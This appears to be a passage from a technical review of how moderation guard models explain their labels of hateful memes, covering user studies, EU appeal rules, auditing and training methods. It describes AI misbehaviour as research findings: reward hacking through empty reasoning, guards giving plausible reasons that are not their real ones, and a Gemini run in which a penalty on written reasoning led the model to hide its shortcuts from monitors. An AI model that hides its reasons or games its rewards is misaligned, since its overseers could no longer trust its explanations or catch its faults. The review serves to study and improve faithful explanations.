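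The nearest evidence on images concerns people who can't see the picture, such as blind users of a VLM. A moderator would be in a similar position if a platform blurred a disturbing image and showed the guard's explanation instead. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) showed participants a question about an everyday photograph, a VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the photograph. Participants judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure. The VLM, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, had answered half of the 100 questions correctly. Participants who saw only the explanation accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers.

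He and colleagues then added scores for the quality of the explanation. The first, Visual Fidelity, is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second VLM confirms, much like the Visual Evidence Score for memes. The second, Contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

Contrastiveness = P(E entails a₀) / [P(E entails a₀) + P(E entails a₁) + … + P(E entails aₙ)]

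Here E is the explanation with any mention of the possible answers hidden, a₀ is the VLM's answer, and a₁ to aₙ are the alternatives. A separate language model estimates each probability.

In one example, a VLM wrongly labeled a photograph as noon instead of afternoon. It cited a clock without giving the time and invented shadows cast by a sun at its peak. Half of the visual details in its explanation passed the check, for a Visual Fidelity of 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also supported "afternoon" with 0.72, so its Contrastiveness was 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, and a score this low is a reason not to trust the answer.

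The next table shows results from 300 judgements in each condition. Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" responses.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity score | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Details that passed or failed the check | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |
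| Product of the two scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Even a random number reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, about two thirds of the reduction from the real product score. But it did so by making people more suspicious in general, so they also rejected more correct answers and their accuracy hardly changed. The product score improved accuracy by 11.1 points because it helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Listing which details had failed the check helped almost as much, and a moderator who can see the image could look at those details.

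A supplementary experiment showed participants the answer first, then the explanation, then the quality scores. Across the seven groups that judged the same kind of question, seeing the explanation raised the share of definite verdicts from 29% to 76%, but the accuracy of those verdicts rose only from 59% to 61%.

Moderators could use similar scores, but the scores would not catch every bad explanation. Of the four invented explanations of the skunk meme, the one that describes the skunk as a rubbish bag should get a low Visual Fidelity score, and the one that concludes the teasing "would distress nobody" should get a low Contrastiveness score. The explanation that describes nonexistent sexual harassment could score well on both, because the picture does show a skunk and harassment would justify the label. The explanation from the guard that labels every skunk "harmful" could also score well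 on both, because everything it states about the meme is true.

### Interpretations of hateful memes

*Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) studies explanations of memes with moderators in mind. In its IntMeme system, a vision-language model writes a three-sentence interpretation of a meme, and a separate classifier uses both the meme and the interpretation to choose a label. Three university students rated the interpretations of 150 hateful memes from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.78 for clarity, 3.21 for accuracy, 3.38 for cultural relevance, 3.15 for helpfulness and 3.23 for recognizing the hateful elements.

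Hee and Lee conclude that the interpretations are useful for moderation, but the students rated them without making any moderation decisions. Every meme was hateful, so the study also can't show whether an interpretation would lead a moderator to remove a harmless meme. Helpfulness scores were modest, with 71 of the 150 interpretations scoring 3 or less.

An explanation could mislead a moderator even when the label is correct. In one published example, a meme combined an image of a crowd waving rainbow flags with a question about when the reader had last seen so many mentally ill people on a street. IntMeme correctly labelled the meme hateful, but the interpretation described it as being about people with mental illness, when it was an insult to the crowd. A moderator who relied on the interpretation would record the wrong target.

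The classifier may not have relied on the interpretation either. On Facebook's hateful memes, it had an AUROC of 78.5 (out of 100) with the meme alone, 77.3 with the interpretation alone and 81.5 with both. The interpretations contained useful information, but the classifier could have reached many of the same labels without them.

### A moderator checking a flag

A moderator reviewing a flagged post needs an explanation that describes the post accurately and names the correct harm. The moderator can see the post, knows the policy and makes a new decision, so how the guard reached its decision matters little. False details waste time at best. Naming the wrong harm can do more damage because it directs the moderator to the wrong rule. If the explanation of the skunk meme cites sexual harassment, a moderator may find nothing sexual and clear the meme without considering whether it is an insult.

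An explanation can help a moderator even if it is post-hoc. The moderator can check an argument about a meme by comparing each claim with the picture, the caption and the policy, just as a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it. If the explanation is only for this purpose, the guard doesn't have to write it. A label-only guard such as LeanGuard could flag posts, and another model could write the arguments.

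This defence of post-hoc explanations holds only if the reader can check them. A moderator who sees only a blurred image can't confirm that it shows a skunk, and one who doesn't know a community's symbols can't tell whether a claim about their meaning is true. Participants in the study by He and colleagues couldn't check the explanations they were given either, and they accepted most of the wrong answers.

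A one-sided argument can omit the fact that would change the decision, even if every claim in it is true. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a VLM to "reason strictly in favour of the provided label" and express no doubt, whether the label is "harmful" or "non-harmful". A model that can argue well for either label will sometimes produce a good argument for the wrong one. Moderators therefore also need the strongest argument for the other label, at least for the kinds of posts that the guard model often mislabels.

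### A user contesting a removal

A user who appeals needs to know the actual reason for the decision. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content to send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement is meant to help users understand and potentially challenge moderation decisions.

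The statement must include "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Where applicable, it must also describe the use of automated means. If the platform considers the content illegal, it must name the legal ground and explain why the content falls under it. The German civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte notes this requirement in its complaint against Facebook, *April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), and argues that users must be able to understand the key factual basis of a decision.

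On a plain reading, "relied on" requires more than a plausible justification. If a guard automatically removes a post because it shows a skunk, a statement that the caption mocked someone cites a fact the guard did not rely on. But if a moderator reads the explanation, checks the caption and removes the post for that reason, the platform's decision does rely on the caption, even though the guard's flag did not. Human review can therefore turn a post-hoc explanation into a true statement of reasons, but only if the moderator considers those reasons rather than simply approving the flag.

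An inaccurate explanation can hide a model's fault even when appeals succeed. Suppose a guard model wrongly reacts to skunks, and a wildlife charity posts a photograph of one captioned "meet our smelliest volunteer". The model removes the post and writes that the caption humiliates a volunteer. The charity replies that the volunteer is the skunk, and a reviewer restores the post. A week later, the model removes another skunk photograph with a different caption and again cites the caption as the reason. The charity can win every appeal without anyone learning that the skunks trigger the removals.

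A platform can avoid some of this by building the explanation from a record of the decision. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a system for moderating Reddit communities in which several models vote on a post. The system logs each model's vote and confidence, and GPT-4o turns the log into a short explanation, with a headline such as "Review: Hate Speech; Low Consensus". All 120 explanations checked by hand matched the log. These explanations show how the models voted, but they can't show why each model voted that way.

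Appeals are also about to become easier on Facebook and Instagram. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission legally bound Meta to its commitments to simplify reporting and appeals, and gave the company four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If more users appeal, more will dispute the reason the platform gave.

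### An auditor looking for bias or shortcuts

Auditors can use a guard's explanations to check it for bias only if the explanations are faithful. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes how, under the Digital Services Act, platforms' statements of reasons go into a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms also publish yearly risk assessments and reports by outside auditors, which Scott and Jahangir (2026) made searchable with an AI tool in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. If guards write the statements of reasons and those reasons are unfaithful, counting them will show how often guards cite each rule, but not what triggers removals.

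The comparison with a mathematical proof fails here because a guard can be biased in which posts it flags, even if every explanation it writes is correct. For example, a guard might enforce a rule against insults only when the picture includes a woman in a headscarf. Every post it removed would contain an insult, and every explanation would correctly quote the insult and cite the rule, so a moderator could check each one and find nothing wrong. The same insults would stay up when the picture showed anyone else, but no explanation would mention this because the guard only writes explanations of harm for posts it flags.

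An auditor could look for this bias with a counterfactual test that swaps the headscarf for a hat, or by comparing removal rates for posts that contain the same words. Neither test uses the guard's explanations, so both also work on guards that output only a label.

*FBHM* (2026) applies this approach to hateful memes. It covers parts of a meme's image or text and records which changes flip the model's label, to show whether the model relied on the picture, the words or both. It also groups similar mistakes, such as harmless memes containing the phrase "when u hate immigrants" that a model had labelled hateful. An auditor who found such a group might suspect that the model was reacting to the words "hate" and "immigrants" together, and could test this by changing one word at a time.

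## Training models to explain their labels better

Developers can train a guard to write better explanations by scoring its outputs and rewarding high scores. Grounding, harm attribution and entailment are the easiest properties to score, because a program or a model judge can compare an explanation with the image, the human annotations or the label. Faithfulness is harder to score because it depends on what produced the label. None of the five training methods in this section rewards faithfulness directly.

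Three of the methods use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The guard writes several outputs for the same meme, each with an explanation and a label, and a program gives each output a reward R. Training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a guard writes eight outputs for the skunk meme and gets a reward of 1 for the label "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". If six outputs have the right label, A is 0.58 for each of those six and −1.73 for each of the other two. If all eight are right, every output has the same reward and the guard learns nothing from the meme.

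The advantage A applies to the whole output, so rewarding a correct label also reinforces the explanation that came with it. If the guard describes the skunk as a rubbish bag and then gives the right label, training makes the false description more likely too. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen guard with ordinary GRPO, its accuracy rose by 4.5 to 9.4 points on their four sets of memes. But its Visual Evidence Score (VES), the share of visual claims that a verifier accepts, fell slightly on all four.

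### Teaching categories and rewarding certainty

ExPO-HM, the explain-first detector for hateful memes, improves explanations without scoring their wording. Mei and colleagues modelled its training on how human moderators learn. The guard first learns to output the correct category for each meme, using a policy manual that lists the types of attack and target groups with descriptions from the annotation guidelines. In the next stage, which uses GRPO, the guard explains before it answers. For the first half of this stage, it only names categories. In the second half, it only decides whether the meme is hateful on half of the questions.

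The reward has three parts. The guard gets 1 point for following the output format and up to 1 point for a correct answer, with partial credit when it names some of the right categories. The third part, worth at most 0.2, depends on how certain the guard is of its label after writing the explanation. Mei and colleagues measure this with conditional decision entropy (CDE):

CDE = −Σ P(y | x, r) × log P(y | x, r)

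As before, x is the input, r is the explanation and y is the label, and the sum runs over the possible labels. With two labels and natural logarithms, CDE is 0 if the guard assigns all the probability to one label and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly. The table converts the published settings into approximate levels of certainty.

| Certainty after the explanation | CDE | Reward if the label is right | Reward if the label is wrong |
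|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 0.1 or less | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 80% or less | 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.20 |

Mei and colleagues added the parts of the training to a 7B guard model one at a time and tested each version on Hateful Memes. The first three result columns are F1 scores. The explanation score is a model judge's rating, out of 10, of how well the explanation matches a human-written reason.

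| Training | Hateful or not | Type of attack | Target | Explanation score | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| With categories first as well | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| With the certainty reward as well | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

This training most clearly improves harm attribution, with the largest gains in naming the attack and the target. Most of that gain came before Mei and colleagues added the certainty reward. They also tried teaching the guard from human-written reasons instead of the policy manual. After the rest of the training, that guard's explanations scored 5.7, compared with 6.2 with the manual, so copying good explanations helped less than learning the categories those explanations need.

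Mei and colleagues treat low CDE as a sign of good reasoning and report a correlation of −0.78 between CDE and the judge's scores across 60 results. But each result is an average for a whole trained model. Better training can lower CDE and improve explanations separately, so the correlation doesn't show that a single guard's explanations are better when they are more certain.

CDE can also be low when the explanation has no effect on the label. The guard that labels every skunk "harmful" is certain of its label whatever it writes, so it would receive the full 0.2 whenever "harmful" is correct. A guard whose label does depend on its explanation could lower CDE by ending every explanation with an explicit verdict and copying it. The reward therefore encourages a decisive label, and perhaps an explanation that entails it, but it can't distinguish a label that follows from the stated reasons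 from one that was determined before the explanation was written.

The certainty reward didn't make the guard noticeably unsure when it was wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the guard was on average more certain when it was wrong (a CDE of 0.226, where lower means more certain) than when it was right (0.278). ExPO-HM reversed this, with a CDE of 0.048 when the guard was wrong and 0.019 when it was right. With two labels, however, a CDE of 0.048 still corresponds to about 99% certainty. Mei and colleagues call the difference a clear separation, but it is too small for a moderator to use to pick out the mistakes.

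### Learning the background before judging

A guard may need background on an event, a public figure or a symbol to explain a meme. *Learn Before You Judge* presents ProKDA, which teaches the guard this background before training it to label memes. For each training meme, one AI agent writes one or two Wikipedia queries. A second agent uses the results to explain what the text conveys, what the picture conveys and what they mean together. Both agents are given the correct label and the target of the attack. The guard first learns to write out this material, and then learns to output only "yes" or "no".

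The last stage trains the guard on memes it labels with low confidence. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), with the correct label as the preferred answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. The 7B guard performed best when this stage used only memes on which its confidence was below 60%.

On Hateful Memes, a 7B model trained on labels alone was 75.6% accurate. The same model was 72.0% accurate when trained to write the background explanation and the label together, and 83.5% accurate with ProKDA. *Learn Before You Judge* attributes the difference to interference between the two tasks when a model learns them at once. ProKDA's macro-F1 of 83.4 is higher than ExPO-HM's 81.1 on the same base model, so a guard doesn't have to explain first to reach this accuracy.

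The explanations improved as well. Three master's students rated them from 1 to 5. Average soundness rose from 2.14 for the original model to 3.51 after the background stage and 3.67 after the two label stages, while average persuasiveness rose from 2.39 to 3.82 and then 4.06. The later gains came even though the label stages didn't train the guard to explain. *Learn Before You Judge* concludes that learning to detect hate focuses the explanations on hateful intent. A simpler possibility is that the guard recognized more of the hateful memes. Its explanations would then argue for the right label more often, and raters who compared them with a human reason for why the meme is hateful would score them higher.

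The ratings measure plausibility and harm attribution. By the end of training, the guard model labels content without explaining first, so an explanation it writes afterwards or in a separate answer can't have influenced the label.

### Rewarding claims that the picture supports

TCG-RL, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, trains a guard to make fewer false claims about the picture. The guard can crop, resize or rotate the image before it writes its explanation and label. Its total reward is

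R = λ₁ × format + λ₂ × label + λ₃ × F + C

where the λs are weights and F is a reward for grounding based on the VES. (Wang and colleagues don't give F's full formula, and one of their remarks suggests that it may also score harm attribution.) C compares the guard's explanation with one written without image tools. Before training, the original Qwen model explains every training meme without tools, and the researchers store the VES of each explanation. During training, they subtract the stored score from the VES of the guard's new explanation:

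| Difference from the stored score | C |
|---|---|
| Higher by more than ε | +λ₄ |
| Within ε either way | 0 |
| Lower by more than ε | −λ₄ |

The margin ε keeps small, possibly accidental differences from counting. For example, with ε at 0.05, a stored score of 0.80 and a new score of 1.00 would earn the guard +λ₄.

Wang and colleagues intend C to reward tools only when they help, but the published formula doesn't depend on whether the guard used a tool. A guard that learned to write safer descriptions without using one would get the same bonus, because the stored explanation comes from the untrained model. Comparing the current guard with and without tools would better isolate the tools' effect.

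| | Harm-C accuracy | Harm-C VES | Average accuracy, four datasets | Average VES, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.4 | 73.3 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 75.4 |
| Thyme | 78.9 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| TCG-RL without C | 74.8 | 81.9 | 72.3 | 86.7 |
| TCG-RL | 78.0 | 94.5 | 74.4 | 96.3 |

Removing C lowers the VES considerably. But C and F both reward the VES, so removing C also reduces the total weight on grounding. Wang and colleagues don't report a version that removes C and increases λ₃ to compensate, so the VES may fall because of the reduced weight rather than the loss of the comparison with a tool-free explanation.

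The VES was both the training reward and the measure of success, so the guard was trained to produce claims that an automatic checker accepts and then evaluated with the same checking procedure. The test memes were new, so what the guard learned does generalise. It may have learned to describe pictures accurately, to avoid claims that are hard to verify, or to make claims that this verifier tends to accept by mistake. Human checks of a sample, or a verifier from another model family, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

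Wang and colleagues say that TCG-RL also makes explanations more concise. A shorter explanation contains fewer claims that can fail, and its VES rises if the guard drops the claims most likely to fail. They don't report how many claims each explanation contains before and after training, so readers can't tell how much of the gain in VES comes from leaving claims out.

One of the paper's examples suggests that omission matters. On the meme in which Thyme mistook bleach for cough drops, TCG-RL zoomed in on the captions, quoted them correctly and chose the right label, "harmful". But its explanation mentions only "a political figure and a product", without saying that the product is bleach. A check for false claims would pass this vague wording, even though it leaves out the fact that makes the advice dangerous.

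The accuracy figures are also a reason to doubt that the guard sees better. TCG-RL's average VES is about 20 points above Thyme's, but its average accuracy is almost the same. If the guard had identified more of the important objects and used them in its decisions, we would expect better labels. Perhaps most of the corrected claims were about details that don't affect the label, such as the type of hat. Training may also have changed what the guard writes more than how it decides.

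Harm attribution improved less evenly than grounding. On the Safety Attribution Score, which measures whether explanations identify the right harm, TCG-RL gained 10.1 points over the plain prompt on MAMI, but only 2.0 on Harm-C and 0.2 on Harm-P.

### Selecting explanations and aligning attention heads

ConsisGuard, the text-only guard, is meant to write explanations that apply the policy correctly and entail its labels. Wang, Chu and colleagues select good examples for it to imitate instead of rewarding its own explanations. DeepSeek-R1 writes an explanation from the policy, the input and the correct label. A model judge scores whether the explanation applies the policy correctly and whether the label follows from it. The guard then learns to reproduce the explanations that meet a threshold score, along with their labels.

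A guard can learn to write consistent explanations without using them, so Wang, Chu and colleagues added a second step that acts on the model's internal activity. They used causal tracing, which changes the activity of one part of a model at a time and measures the effect on the output. They found one set of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that matters for writing the explanation and another that matters for choosing the label.

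For each set, they add up the heads' average activity to get a vector, v_R for the explanation and v_Y for the label. They also compute reference vectors, v_R* and v_Y*, from highly consistent examples. The alignment loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η × ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its reference, and the last preserves the difference between the two vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number, with references of 2 for the explanation and 5 for the label. If the guard's values are 3 and 6, both are off by 1 but the difference is still 3, so the loss is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If they are 3 and 4, both are again off by 1, but the difference has shrunk to 1, so the loss is 1 + 1 + 4η.

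The total training loss combines this with the loss for reproducing the selected explanations and a penalty for drifting too far from the guard as it was after the first step.

Wang, Chu and colleagues describe the last term of L, which preserves a relation between two averages, as preserving the link between reasoning and decision. But a guard could match both reference vectors and still ignore the content of its explanations, because the loss doesn't measure whether the label changes when the guard is given a different explanation.

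| 7B guard | F1, user prompts | Consistency, user prompts | F1, AI replies | Consistency, AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |
| Without aligning the heads | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
| Without the selected explanations | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |

Most of the improvement in labels came from the selected explanations. Aligning the heads added 0.5 points of F1 on user prompts and 0.9 on AI replies. It raised consistency by about 0.3, which is less than the gap between the paper's two scores for the same untrained model on user prompts. Aligning randomly chosen heads or the model's last layer helped less, which is some evidence that causal tracing found relevant parts of the model.

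Both of the judge's criteria were useful for selecting examples. Dropping the policy score lowered F1 on user prompts from 81.58 to 79.90, while dropping the entailment score lowered it to 80.88. Choosing explanations that applied the right rule therefore improved the labels more than choosing explanations that matched the labels.

### Rewarding length and familiar wording

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, trained an 8B Qwen model to reason privately about a meme, then label it, and then write an explanation for people to read. Only the private reasoning can influence the label, because the explanation comes after it.

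The model first learned from examples. GPT-4.1 wrote the private reasoning with access to the correct labels, and the public explanations came from the MemeXplain dataset, in which GPT-4o had explained existing labels. GRPO followed, with a reward made up of five scores:

R = 0.35 × format + 0.35 × label + 0.12 × similarity + 0.10 × reasoning length + 0.08 × explanation length

The similarity score is METEOR, which measures word overlap between the public explanation and the reference and also matches related word forms and synonyms. The explanation-length score is highest at 100 words and falls to 0.14 at 60 or 140. The reasoning-length score is 1 for any length of 150 or more, 0.61 at 100 and 0.14 at 50.

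Only the similarity score depends on the explanation's content, and it rewards resemblance to GPT-4o's justification. This could improve harm attribution when that justification identifies the right harm, but the score gives no credit for a true reason that the justification lacks. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the private reasoning, so filler would receive the same reward as a careful analysis of the same length.

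Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues added the reasoning-length score because, in earlier runs, the model's outputs became shorter as its reward rose, and some of its reasoning was empty or meaningless. The problem was worst on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes labelled for propaganda. The researchers call it reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the designers wanted.

The length score stopped the collapse but hardly changed the accuracy of the labels. On ArMeme, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6% when the score was added, while macro-F1, which gives rare classes equal weight, rose from 0.577 to 0.597. On Hateful Memes, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0%. These small differences suggest that the labels didn't depend much on the missing reasoning. They aren't conclusive, because both versions had started from GPT-4.1's reasoning, which partly prevented the collapse.

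Training improved the labels more than the explanations. On Hateful Memes, GRPO with the length score raised accuracy from 79.2% to 82.0%, while METEOR, which measures similarity to a reference explanation, rose only from 0.50 to 0.52. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues don't present this similarity as a measure of faithful reasoning.

They also tried a final stage without human labels that rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Macro-F1 rose slightly on ArMeme. On Hateful Memes, the share of hateful memes the model caught fell from 72.9% to 64.4% because it increasingly answered "not hateful". This kind of training would also make a guard's verdicts look consistent in a resampling test, since it rewards giving the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

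### Penalties that hide the reason

Penalizing what a model writes can make things worse if the model keeps the behaviour and stops mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was largely solved. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

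Google's model was not a moderation guard, but rewarding a guard for its explanations could have the same effect. Suppose the guard that reacts to skunks accurately explains its label by writing, "The picture contains a skunk, so the meme is harmful." A METEOR reward would give this explanation a low score, because the reference explanation would discuss the mock compliment. If a developer used ConsisGuard's judge as a reward, it would also mark the explanation down. Under either reward, the guard could raise its score by writing about the caption while still basing its label on the skunk.

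ConsisGuard carries less of this risk because its judge only selects explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, so training never penalizes the guard for stating the real reason for its label. The guard still learns only from reasons that sound acceptable, and may give one when its real reason is different.

A VES reward would not penalize the honest skunk explanation, since the picture does contain a skunk. But it would penalize a guard that mistook the skunk for a rubbish bag and wrote that in its explanation, even though the explanation would be faithful. The guard could then raise its VES by learning to recognize skunks, or by writing "an object" while still mistaking the skunk for a rubbish bag, which would leave the fault unfixed.

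ExPO-HM's rewards put the least pressure on the text of the explanation, because they depend on the format, the answer and the guard's certainty. They can still favour an unfaithful explanation that accompanies a correct label, but they don't create an incentive to conceal a bad one.

### Testing a guard after training

None of the five papers reports a counterfactual test of explanations among its main experiments. Wang and colleagues call part of TCG-RL's reward "counterfactual", but that part compares two explanations of the same unedited meme.

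Researchers could run such a test on the versions they have already trained for their ablations. For ExPO-HM, they could collect the guard's explanations for a set of memes before and after training with the certainty reward, then replace the captions that those explanations cite. If the reward made explanations more faithful, the later guard's labels for the edited memes should more often match what its explanations imply. For guards that explain first, researchers could also insert an explanation that supports the opposite label, to test whether ConsisGuard's alignment of attention heads makes the label depend more on the explanation.

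A higher pass rate after training could mean that the guard labels memes better. Sensible explanations imply sensible labels, so a more accurate guard will pass more often even if its explanations don't reflect its reasons. Mayne and colleagues used explanations borrowed from another model as a control, which would also help check for this. If the borrowed explanations predicted the trained guard's labels as well as its own did, training would not have made its explanations more informative about its own decisions.

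Developers could also use the counterfactual test as a training reward. The guard would explain its label, a program would edit the feature the guard cited, and the guard would earn a point if its new label fitted the explanation. Unlike the five methods, this would train the guard to give reasons that match how it labels content. The guard might still learn to write explanations so vague that any label would fit them, so the reward would need to favour explanations that make specific predictions. Researchers would also need to test whether this worked using kinds of edits that were not in the training data.
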